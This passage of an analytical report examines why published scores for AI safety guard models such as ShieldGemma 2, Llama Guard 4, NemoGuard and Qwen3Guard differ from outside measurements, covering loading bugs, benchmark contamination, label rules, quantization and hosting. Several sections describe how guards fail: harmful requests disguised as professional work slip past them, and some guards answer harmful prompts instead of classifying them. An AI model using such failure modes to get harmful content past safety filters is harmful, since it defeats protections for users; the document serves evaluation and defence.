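The reply also refers to "a specific Image Classification Head". The code has no such head, since the class runs Gemma 3 and picks out the scores of two tokens. The misunderstanding may come from the library's documentation. Hugging Face's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) has two sensible examples at the top, but further down it describes the class as having an image classification head, "e.g. for ImageNet", a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 categories. The example in that part loads plain Gemma 3 instead of ShieldGemma 2, gives it a picture of a cat with no policy or question, and looks up the answer in the label mapping. This part reads like standard text for image classifiers that nobody adapted to ShieldGemma 2.

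### Why the loader only warns

When the Transformers library loads a model, it reads the configuration file and builds a network of the right shape. It then copies each tensor, or block of numbers, from the weights file into the part of the network with the same name. If the file has no tensor for a part, the library fills that part with random values, prints a warning and continues loading.

This behavior was designed to help people train new classifiers. They commonly take a network trained on general text, add a new final layer, and train the result on labeled examples. The new layer usually starts with random values. The forum thread *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models* describes this case with BERT, an older language model. BERT's file has no classification layer, so the library creates a random one and shows a warning that it needs training. The same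 behavior makes no sense for a finished guard model, but the loader can't detect whether the user plans to train it.

Users also learn to ignore the warning. In *Weights of pre-trained BERT model not initialized*, a user asked whether missing weights were why their model gave no predictions. The answer was that the task didn't use those weights, so "you can safely ignore it". That may have been right in this case, but the warning looks much the same when the missing layer produces the classifier's verdict.

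A missing-weights warning can appear even when every tensor is present. In *Some weights of Gemma3TextModel were not initialized from the model checkpoint*, ShukantP loaded a small Gemma 3 model through a general-purpose class and got this warning. The tensor names in the file began with "model.", but the class looked for names without that prefix, so it treated the weights as missing. A class made for text generation loaded them properly.

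Transformers can return a list of the missing tensors on request, according to the forum thread *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, but the published ShieldGemma 2 code doesn't use this option. If a script ran unattended, the warning would be left in a log, and anyone testing the model that way could mistake a loading fault for a weak classifier.

### Weights or library

Google's upload can be complete without the missing tensor. Language models often use one table of numbers both to read tokens at the input and to score them at the output, which is called weight tying. The file then needs only one copy, and the library connects it to both places. NVIDIA's *Model Quirks* says that all sizes of Gemma 3 work this way. Gemma 2 did too. In *Question about lm_head weights in Gemma-2-9b-it model*, mjkmain asked why the file had no lm_head although the model worked, and JaronTHU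 explained that the input and output layers were the same.

The fault is therefore more likely to lie in the step that should have connected the two. In version 4 of Transformers, that step calls a function on the model's class to find the output layer. In the May 2026 copy of Hugging Face's code for ShieldGemma 2, this function passes the call to the decoder, the part of Gemma 3 that processes text. But the name in Haulyn5's warning, model.lm_head.weight, places the output layer next to the decoder, not inside it. If the 4.56.2 code did the same, the library would have searched the decoder, found no output layer to connect and left the layer's weights random.

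The earlier thread about invalid scores is some evidence that the published weights worked. In cuiyi0326's one valid row, "Yes" had a probability of 0.000000015. In the reply, which used a newer version of the library, the same row had 0.000000018. Presumably both runs used the bee photograph from Google's sample code. Two separately randomized layers would be unlikely to agree so closely on such an extreme value, so the output layer was probably intact in both runs. If so, the same weights worked in early versions of the library and failed in a later one, unless Google changed the file in between.

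On this evidence, the library was at fault in both cases, but for different reasons. An upgrade fixed the invalid scores, but the random layer appeared in a version released months later. If the layer was random because tying failed, connecting the output layer to the input table by hand should repair the model without any training. Google also had a part in this, because Hugging Face says that Ryan Mullins, one of ShieldGemma 2's developers, contributed the model's code to Transformers.

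It is less certain that the random layer accounts for all of Haulyn5's 50%. Nobody in the thread ran the same images on an older version or checked whether the scores changed after a restart. The input may also have been faulty. In *Expected Processor Behavior*, fhenkel ran code much like the card's and found two start markers at the front of the prompt instead of one. How much the extra marker affects ShieldGemma 2's accuracy is unknown, but any effect would extend to users whose output layer had loaded correctly.

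## 2025 to 2026: Published scores and independent measurements

Anyone can spot a wrong label name by running one obvious example, but checking a performance figure requires running the model on the same test in the same way. Since 2025, several groups have measured other publishers' guard models, often to compare them with their own. Their results frequently differ from the published scores, but the tests usually differ too, in which case both figures can be right.

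### NemoGuard's F1 on WildGuardTest

NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from NVIDIA, judges the user's message and the chatbot's response in one pass and writes both verdicts in JSON. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reported an F1 of 77.5% for NemoGuard on the responses in WildGuardTest, a public test set from AI2. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) compared NemoGuard with their own guard. They write that they could reproduce every reported score except this one, which they measured at 64.5%.

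A gap of 13 points is unusual on this test. Three teams' scores for Llama Guard 3 were within half a point of each other: 70.0% from Ghosh and colleagues, 69.9% from Hoover and colleagues, and 69.5% from Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that makes the safety classifier Qwen3Guard.

However, the gap isn't enough to show that NVIDIA's figure of 77.5% is wrong, because the 64.5% is the average of only three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.71 points. The standard error of the average is 7.71 / √3, or about 4.5 points, so the gap is 2.9 standard errors wide. That would be significant with many runs, but with three, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 45% to 84%, which includes 77.5%. If the true average were 77.5%, the average of three runs would be at least this far from it about one time in ten.

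The standard deviation, which is more informative than the average, was 0.43 for WildGuard and 1.41 for Llama Guard 3 on the same test. Hoover and colleagues found that some of NemoGuard's JSON answers had a "User Safety" entry but lacked the "Response Safety" verdict they needed.

Their prompt may have caused this. NVIDIA's card for NemoGuard specifies an output format with "User Safety" first, "Response Safety" second and the categories last. The prompt that Hoover and colleagues print opens by asking for both ratings, as NVIDIA's does, but its output format leaves out "User Safety". NVIDIA trained the model to begin with that entry, so the model may have written it anyway and then stopped. If so, the 64.5% comes from a prompt that NVIDIA did not document, and there is no mismatch. Chance also played a part, because NVIDIA's card gives no sampling settings and the researchers used a temperature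 of 0.6 in such cases.

Hoover and colleagues don't report how they scored answers without a verdict. If they counted these as "safe", each one about a harmful response was a miss. At a precision of 80%, an F1 of 77.5% requires a recall of 75%, and an F1 of 64.5% requires 54%. Missing verdicts would then have to account for more than a quarter of the harmful responses that NemoGuard otherwise flags. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts were missing in each run, which would show whether they explain the gap.

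The 77.5% appears again in Qwen's comparison of guard models, which gives NemoGuard 81.0%, 81.6%, 77.5% and 86.2% on four tests. All four scores match *Aegis2.0* to the last digit, so Qwen most likely copied them rather than measuring them again.

### Llama Guard 4 on Meta's test and on public tests

In the card that NVIDIA reproduces, Meta claims that Llama Guard 4 "matches or exceeds" the overall performance of Llama Guard 3. The evidence is a set of changes in percentage points, measured on chatbot responses from Meta's in-house test:

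| Test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | +4 | −3 | +8 |
| Seven other languages | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| One image | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Several images | +20 | −1 | +17 |

The comparison in the last row favors the new model because the older one can process only one image, and Meta gave it just the final one. Meta makes the same claim about requests but publishes no figures for them.

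The order is reversed on public tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, averaged F1 over public benchmarks, weighting each by its number of items. Llama Guard 4 scored 65.50% on requests, against 68.80% for Llama Guard 3, and 64.43% on responses, against 65.10%. The difference on responses is too small to mean much. Qwen's comparison supports the difference on requests, with Llama Guard 4 scoring below Llama Guard 3 on all seven English request tests.

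Both sets of results can be true, but a different share of harmful items can't explain why they disagree. Llama Guard 4 had the higher recall and the lower false positive rate on Meta's English test, so its F1 would be higher at any share. The items or their labels must differ in a way that affects the results. Meta omits comparisons with competitors' models because those models follow other safety policies, and the same objection applies to public tests, whose labels also follow other policies. But the two Llama Guards have nearly the same categories, so labels would explain the reversal only if the two models treat borderline cases differently. Outsiders can't check that without Meta's items.

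In Qwen's tests on French, Spanish and Italian responses, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 12 to 13 points lower than Llama Guard 3's in each language, compared with 3 points lower in English on the same benchmark. All three are among Meta's seven languages, for which Meta reports no change on average. Qwen publishes a competing guard, but it had no obvious reason to favor one Llama Guard over the other. Teams that work in those languages should test both models before upgrading.

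### Four causes of a gap

Apart from faulty calculation of the scores, four things can separate a published score from an outside one.

| Cause | What differs | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The items, which outsiders can't obtain | The publisher's score on a public test, or an outsider's on the private one |
| Contamination | Whether the model saw the test items in training | Lower scores on new items of the same kind |
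| Label rules | Which items count as harmful | A different score after relabeling the same items |
| Traffic | The mix of topics, styles and harmful items | Different scores on two samples labeled by one rule |

Scores for the same classifier can differ for several reasons at once, so a registry has to list results from different tests separately. Otherwise, Meta's 61% for Llama Guard 4 on English responses would appear beside Liu and colleagues' 64.43% as if the model had improved.

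A model can gain an advantage on a test without contamination, that is, without having seen any of the test's items. *Aegis2.0* reports that WildGuard scored 88.9% and NVIDIA's guard 82.1% on requests from WildGuardTest, which comes from the same project as WildGuard's training data. On NVIDIA's own test, NVIDIA's guard scored 86.8% and WildGuard 81.9%. Each model did better on the test whose topics and label rules resembled its training data.

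### Young's unpublished prompts

The most striking evidence for contamination comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and did not publish them. Most of these 145 are harmful requests presented as ordinary business or research work.

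Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the unpublished ones. Every guard did worse on the unpublished set, and Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training.

Part of this result comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the unpublished set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the unpublished one, a 31-point drop unrelated to training.

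The estimates below are a rough correction based on Young's figures. They cover only harmful prompts and assume that each guard passed the ten harmless unpublished prompts at its usual rate.

| Guard model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Public harmful prompts caught | Unpublished harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 | 85% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28 | 33% | 25% |
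| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26 | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 7 | 50% | 49% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears after accounting for the shortage of harmless prompts in the unpublished set. The model missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop is real and slightly larger than Young's figure.

It is still unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse, because the two sets of prompts differ in style as well as in whether they had been published. Young describes the public prompts as explicit and the new ones as requests hidden behind a plausible professional reason. Some of the new prompts would be unremarkable from someone who really had that job, but a guard that sees only one message can't verify this. Young also wrote them with an idea of which disguises would work, and lists this as a limitation.

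Labeling rules may explain much of the high public score. About 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts are jailbreak attempts, and Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreaks, which Llama Guard 3 lacks. A guard with that category should do well on these prompts even if its training data did not include them.

Telling contamination apart from difficulty would require newly written jailbreaks of the kinds already in the public collections. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, memorized test items could not be the explanation. Young did not run this comparison and concedes that the study cannot prove contamination. The results are weak evidence about what was in any model's training data, but they are good evidence that a high score on known jailbreaks doesn't carry over to disguised requests, even with a margin of error of about 8 points on the smaller set.

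Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here. Harmful prompts make up 65% of the full set, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored higher than seven of the ten guards.

### Generic prompts and missing verdicts

Young also ran five of the guards with seven different prompt templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point. ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% with a generic template to 69.3% with one meant for Prompt Guard, a difference of 20.7 points. Its own template gave 63.2%, which is 14.6 points higher than the generic one.

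Google requires a set prompt pattern for ShieldGemma, so its weakness under a generic prompt doesn't contradict the documentation. But a tester who uses one prompt for every guard will underrate some of them. Young's method also differed from Google's by sampling a written answer and searching it for a verdict instead of comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The study's low scores for ShieldGemma are therefore hard to compare with Google's.

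NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its outputs, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Some of the answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have flagged. Young found the answers with an automatic search for long, conversational outputs, then checked a sample by hand.

Young attributes this to the models' origins as general assistants, which safety training had not fully overridden. A prompt without the guard's usual instructions could also cause it. Young wrote "model-specific system prompts" for the study, and the paper doesn't show that they match the publishers' templates. Granite Guardian's results suggest such a problem. Young reports that it blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which apparently leaves about 38% with no readable verdict.

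Young calls these answers a new route to harmful content, but users would see them only if a product displayed its guard's output, which few products have reason to do. More likely, a filter would search the output for "unsafe", not find it and let the request through.

### Strict and loose labels

Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. To create training examples for it, Qwen trained some models to lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe", then applied the new label where the two groups' verdicts differed. Users can choose to count "controversial" content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

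Qwen3Guard-8B's strict and loose modes work like two settings of a threshold, and neither suits every test. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, the model has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On the Aegis test set, it has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. Qwen attributes this to differences in test makers' standards, since some accept a borderline request if the chatbot is likely to handle it well, while others want it blocked at the start.

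Qwen reports an average of 90.0% for the model on English requests, the highest in its comparison. This figure uses the better mode for each of the seven tests. Strict mode alone averages 86.2% and loose mode 86.3%, both below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a competing guard. Qwen states the method under the table, so this isn't a mismatch. But users can't choose the mode after seeing the right answers, and someone who fixes one mode and gets 86% has reproduced Qwen's results. The choice of mode matters much less for responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6% and the reported figure is 83.9%.

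Liu and colleagues report separate scores for each mode. The same model scores 76.46% in strict mode and 83.72% in loose mode on requests, but 81.27% in strict mode and 79.06% in loose mode on responses. A product that screens both might reasonably use a different mode for each.

Other software adds its own mapping of the classifier's verdicts. Mozilla.ai's *qwen3 guard* page describes code that blocks controversial content unless the user sets `strict=False`. The code also converts the verdicts into risk scores of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so blocking content with `score >= 0.5` gives strict mode and blocking content with `score > 0.5` gives loose mode.

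### Recall on 79,331 texts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, May 2026) reports the biggest differences between guards. It ranks 14 guards by recall on 79,331 texts from four public sources. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84.0% recall, while Llama Guard 4 reached 33.3% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached 24.9%. The researchers conclude that many widely used guards are dangerously conservative about flagging content.

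Qwen3Guard ranks first only in strict mode. In loose mode, its recall falls to 46.8%, which would put it tenth. The precision figures imply that strict mode also flagged 46% of the safe texts, compared with 7% in loose mode and 11% for Llama Guard 4. Harsh and colleagues argue that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm, but few products would be viable if they blocked nearly half of their harmless traffic.

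Most of the labels come from Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments with Perspective scores, supplies 85% of the items and all of the safe ones. The researchers labeled an item unsafe if any of seven kinds of toxicity scored above 0.5. Perspective and Llama Guard had already disagreed widely in a 2024 test by Luong and colleagues. Llama Guard 4, which has no profanity category, flagged 12% of the profanity items and 81% of the violence items.

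Llama Guard 4's recall rises from 24.9% to 50.0% when the labeling threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the guard's verdicts stay the same. The labels are also based on the average toxicity of each fragment and its continuation, but the researchers evaluated the guards on prompts only, so some labels may depend on text that the guards did not receive.

The mix of sources matters as much. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 93% in StrongREJECT, two collections of requests that a chatbot should refuse. It caught 63% in BeaverTails, a larger set with human labels, and 22% in RealToxicityPrompts, which contains fragments of web text. If each source counted equally, its recall would be 68%, about twice the published figure. A company filtering chatbot requests probably sees traffic closer to HarmBench than to RealToxicityPrompts, though HarmBench and StrongREJECT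 together contribute only 257 items.

Llama Guard 4 is still not a strong filter for insults and threats, and the 33.3% figure is a useful warning for anyone who needs one. It doesn't contradict Meta's 69%, which was measured on responses to chatbot users under Meta's own policy.

Scores can be even lower on custom rules. Hoover and colleagues built a test around business policies, such as rules about discounts and customer data. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1% on it when given the policy as an extra category. Like celmore25's banking categories, these rules are very different from ordinary content moderation.

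### Outside confirmation and low published scores

Outside tests sometimes support a publisher's claims. GuardBench, a benchmark from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 datasets in five languages. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on its leaderboard. The best four scored 86% or 85%, and the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

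IBM made the announcement itself, but outsiders chose the tests and presented GuardBench before IBM released the models. Contamination is still possible, because only five of the 40 datasets were new and IBM could have trained on the other 35. The benchmark's breadth is more reassuring than its timing, because a guard that suited only one test maker's labeling rules would be unlikely to lead across 40 datasets.

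Granite Guardian 3.2 5B blocked only half of the harmful prompts in Young's study but ranked third on GuardBench. Harder prompts may explain some of the difference. But because 38% of prompts got no readable verdict, the set-up of Young's test is a more likely explanation than a weak model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes and classifies text under whatever policy the user writes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one on an internal test.

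OpenAI used a strict scoring rule. It supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every one of them right. If the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. For comparison, its general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and an unreleased internal model scored 52.2%.

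On two public tests, the smaller model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better. The report shows that publishers sometimes release unflattering numbers, although outsiders can't rerun the internal test.

Harsh and colleagues' recall of 24.9% for the smaller model does not necessarily contradict those F1 scores, because they wrote their own policies for it, based on categories from the US standards agency NIST. The model takes its rules from the user, so its results depend partly on the policy text. A fair check of OpenAI's public scores would need the same datasets and policies that OpenAI used. OpenAI used its internal policies for one test and a short handwritten prompt for the other.

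## 2025 to 2026: Compressed copies and hosted versions under the same name

A published score applies to the files the publisher tested. Many people run a different version, such as a copy someone else compressed to fit on a laptop or one hosted on a company's servers. These versions usually keep the original's name and often its model card, even if nobody has repeated the original tests on them.

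| Step | What happens | What may no longer match the card |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training changes the weights | Any measured result |
| Quantization | Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves memory | Verdicts on borderline inputs |
| Conversion | Someone rewrites the files for another program | The prompt, the tokens, the handling of images |
| Hosting | A company runs the model and accepts inputs over the internet | Any of the above, and the version can change without notice |

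### Cards for derived models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were built from which others. Where a model and its parent both had cards, the derived model's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". This wording appeared only for fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of add-on weights), so training software probably added it.

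Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, note that cards for derived models often extend the original model's card, and give a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 2 chat model as an example. Readers can easily mistake the original's benchmark scores for the copy's. A short card that links to a good one and describes what changed is fine, and less risky than a long card that includes the original's results.

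Original releases also contain contradictions. Toma and colleagues used a language model to draft model cards from the files in each repository, and some errors in the drafts came from files that contradicted each other. For BLOOM, a multilingual language model, the configuration file lists a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens and the paper lists 250,680. The extra 200 are probably reserved or padding entries, so both figures may be correct but count slightly different things. For Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model, the configuration file lists 128 frequency channels for the audio input and the paper lists 80. That paper is older than large-v3 and describes earlier Whisper models.

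These discrepancies do little harm, because the software reads the configuration file. Missing thresholds matter more for a classifier. Of the 48 popular cards in the study, 45 gave no decision threshold, although many of the models they describe generate text or images and don't need one. If a classifier has no documented threshold, anyone who compresses it has no official operating point to compare the copy with.

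In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users said they trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. If one person fine-tunes a guard and another compresses the result, the compressed copy is two steps away from the card with the test results. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, recommends that the card of a quantized model state the method, the base model and the expected loss of quality, the last of which requires a test to estimate.

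### Guards after further training

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, then tested them on 20 harmful prompts. The refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Llama Guard 3's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts weakened but did not disappear. The researchers conclude that ordinary specialization on harmless data can stop a guard from working.

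The experiment is poor evidence of how large the damage would be in practice. It counted answers containing refusal phrases, but guards are meant to label requests rather than decline them. WildGuard scored 35% before any extra training, even though Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged 99 of 100 harmful prompts, which suggests that counting refusals is a poor measure of a guard. For Granite Guardian, the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts inside the network fell to 0.00, which would be surprising after such light training and may be a numerical fault. Training on Alpaca also teaches a model to answer questions, whereas a bank adapting a guard would presumably use labeled conversations.

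A smaller effect would still matter. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original model's recall and threshold may not apply to the fine-tuned model. Only a new test can show whether they do.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision on a server

Moving a guard to another program can change its verdicts even if the weights stay the same. In the forum thread *Cannot produce correct output for images Llama Guard 3 11B vision*, a user reported that Meta's guard for images and text labeled certain images "unsafe" when run locally with the Transformers library, but always answered "safe" when run through Text Generation Inference (TGI), Hugging Face's program for serving models. The user said the prompts were identical and had tried sending the image both as a web address and as encoded data.

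The only technical reply came from someone with little experience of TGI who said they were guessing. They suggested that TGI might have no special code for this family of vision models and treat the guard as a text-only model, or that it might prepare the images differently. Nobody tested either idea, and the thread ends without a diagnosis or a fix.

The results would make sense if the image never reached the model. The accompanying text was presumably harmless, so "safe" would be the correct verdict on the text alone. The prompt may also be at fault, because the template the user posted for TGI opens with the start marker for Llama 2, not Llama 3. But the user also got "safe" with the template from Transformers, so the marker is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

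An operator could easily have tested this server by sending two very different images and comparing the probability of "unsafe" for each. Identical values would have suggested that the images had no effect. An operator who tested only with text would have seen nothing wrong.

### A 159-byte chat template

In May 2026, a user of Ollama, a program for running models locally, reported that many models behaved oddly and traced the problem to their chat templates. The thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, concerns a compressed copy of Gemma 4, a general-purpose Google model. The copy was a single GGUF file containing the weights, tokenizer and template. Hugging Face offers such files to Ollama through a registry, which sends a template separately.

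The user downloaded both templates and compared them. The one inside the model file was long and complete. The one from the registry was 159 bytes and had room for a system message, one user message and the reply. The user found the same problem with copies from several uploaders, but apparently not with Ollama's own version of the model.

This is good evidence that the registry served a different template from the one in the file. Templates in model files are usually written in the Jinja language, while Ollama uses the Go language's template syntax. Someone replying in the thread suggested that Hugging Face's software could not translate the Gemma 4 template and substituted a generic one, but no one from Hugging Face or Ollama confirmed this in the thread.

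Gemma 4 can still hold a simple conversation with the short template, although it may lose features such as tool use. A generic template would affect a guard much more, because it would leave out the instruction to classify the message. The thread contains no report of this happening to a guard.

### Compressed files that do not work

Publishers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to coarser values that take 8, 4 or even 2 bits each. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, all versions of models that can write code, and found seven (2.3%) that were practically useless. Six solved none of 164 programming tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They didn't crash, and they produced text at normal speed.

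Patodiya first blamed defective conversion but later corrected this. Rebuilding five of the files from the original weights with the same recipe gave exactly the same numbers, so the recipe itself, rather than file corruption, had ruined the models. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, Patodiya then added a calibration step, which uses sample text to work out where rounding errors matter most. At three compression levels, the model's score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks.

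So even if a user verifies that a file is an exact product of the stated weights and method, it may still not work. Patodiya didn't test any guards, but some are in the same size range, including Llama Guard 3 1B and the smallest ShieldGemma. Testing a guard with one obviously harmful prompt would probably expose a failure this severe.

### Equal accuracy with different verdicts

Milder damage can leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged. Suppose a compressed copy gives a different verdict from the original on 30 of 1,000 prompts. If 15 of these decision flips turn a right verdict into a wrong one and the other 15 do the opposite, accuracy stays the same.

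It matters which of a guard's verdicts flip. Suppose a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate is tested on 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones. In the worst case, all 15 new errors are missed harmful prompts, and all 15 corrections are former false alarms.

| | Original | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 45 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
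| Correct verdicts | 935 | 935 |

Accuracy is 93.5% in both columns, but recall has fallen by 15 points. Real flips would rarely divide so neatly, but a copy that was slightly more likely to answer "safe" would make this kind of error.

Even when a compressed language model is exactly as accurate as its original, the two often get different questions right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model and a test. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. Across all pairings, the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. Most of the data came from volunteers' compressions of 2023 models. For newer compressions from one vendor, the medians were 4.8%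 and 0.9 points.

Singh's August 2026 audit covers 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The claims come from research papers, official model cards and blogs, and vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because the sentence quoted from it did not appear in the source. For the other 16, no source stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, and none released answers to the individual test items behind the claim. Five claims were published with too little information for any numerical assessment. Singh assessed whether the published evidence was enough to support each claim and did not call any of them false.

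Test size was less of a problem. Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, only one rested on fewer items than needed to show that accuracy was within 2 points of the original's. This depends on assumed flip rates, because the sources didn't report any. The formula for the required number of items is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where d is the share of items that flip between right and wrong and m is the largest acceptable difference. A test of this size has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true difference is zero. With 3% flips, it takes 464 items to confirm equivalence within 2 points and 1,855 to confirm it within 1 point.

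A test of a guard's recall needs all of these items to be harmful. If 10% of a test set is harmful and the flip rate is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, the set needs 4,640 prompts to include 464 harmful ones. A model card that reports a compressed guard's accuracy on 1,000 mixed prompts is therefore weak evidence that compression preserved the guard's recall.

Singh wants publishers to declare a margin, test against it, state the sample size the test needed and that they met it, report flips alongside the change in accuracy, and release the individual answers. Naming the compression method is not enough, because in a controlled comparison of two popular 4-bit methods, changing only the sample of calibration text reversed which method scored higher in five of eight cases.

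### Flips without compression

Some verdicts change even when the weights stay the same. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a score slightly and push a borderline input over the threshold. The order depends on the serving program, how many requests it processes together, and sometimes how it configures itself at startup.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured these effects on Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models that choose one answer from a fixed list. Their task is similar to a guard's, though neither model is a guard. In one test, for example, the model chooses which of 77 purposes a bank customer's message has. Each figure below is how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed.

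| Change | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restarting vLLM, 4-bit weights | 20 | 22 |
| Switching to another serving program | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Processing eight requests at a time instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Compressing to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Compressing to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

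Changes other than compression flipped at most 0.92% of decisions, while 4-bit compression flipped 3.5% to 5.8%. The mildest 8-bit compression flipped about as many decisions as restarting a server running a 4-bit model. Blagojevich and Sunderland regard flips from compression as a tradeoff for saving memory, but flips from a restart as a defect, because the operator changed nothing.

Given these figures, if a hosted guard disagreed with a local copy on 20 of 2,400 prompts, that alone would be no reason to suspect different weights. Disagreement on 139 would be hard to explain as noise. The noise level depends on the model and the software, so a tester needs to measure it for each guard. Flips concentrate where a model is unsure, so a guard with most of its scores near 0 or 1 should have fewer.

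Most of the changes again did not show up in accuracy. On 31,275 questions, compressing Clef from 54 GB to 17 GB made 436 decisions worse and about 430 better, so the number of correct answers changed by only six.

The number of bits is also a poor predictor of how many decisions compression will change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter decision model, with a standard 8-bit method in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The compression changed 30% of Laya's decisions, compared with about 1% for the gentlest 8-bit version of Clef. Leaving one kind of layer uncompressed reduced Laya's figure to 2.9%. Khan and Tiwari found at least nine 8-bit copies of Laya on Hugging Face and no accompanying evaluation of changed decisions, but they checked only the repository names and dates, not the model cards.

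Their results also depended on the test questions. Storing Laya's weights in a 16-bit format instead of 32-bit changed 0.2% of decisions on material like its training data and 2.2% on unfamiliar public questions. Laya was close to guessing on the unfamiliar questions, which makes its decisions more likely to change. Even so, a publisher who checks a compressed classifier only on familiar prompts will probably underestimate how many decisions change in use.

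### Old thresholds on updated models

Companies often choose a classifier's threshold once and keep it when they update the underlying model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this practice with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold.

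The study made 18 comparisons using 16 public updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. These failures were much more common in the first half of the study, but the two halves used different input formats and kinds of updates, so the cause is unclear.

The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks prompts, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts above a fixed threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 15%, and the published AUC would still be accurate.

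Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first half. This required no new labels, but it does not guarantee that recall returns to its old level, which a tester can check only with harmful prompts.

A stand-alone guard such as Llama Guard doesn't read the chatbot's activations, so updating the chatbot doesn't change the guard's score for a given text. Replacing the guard with a new version or a compressed copy can change the score, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable.

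### Monitoring hosted moderation

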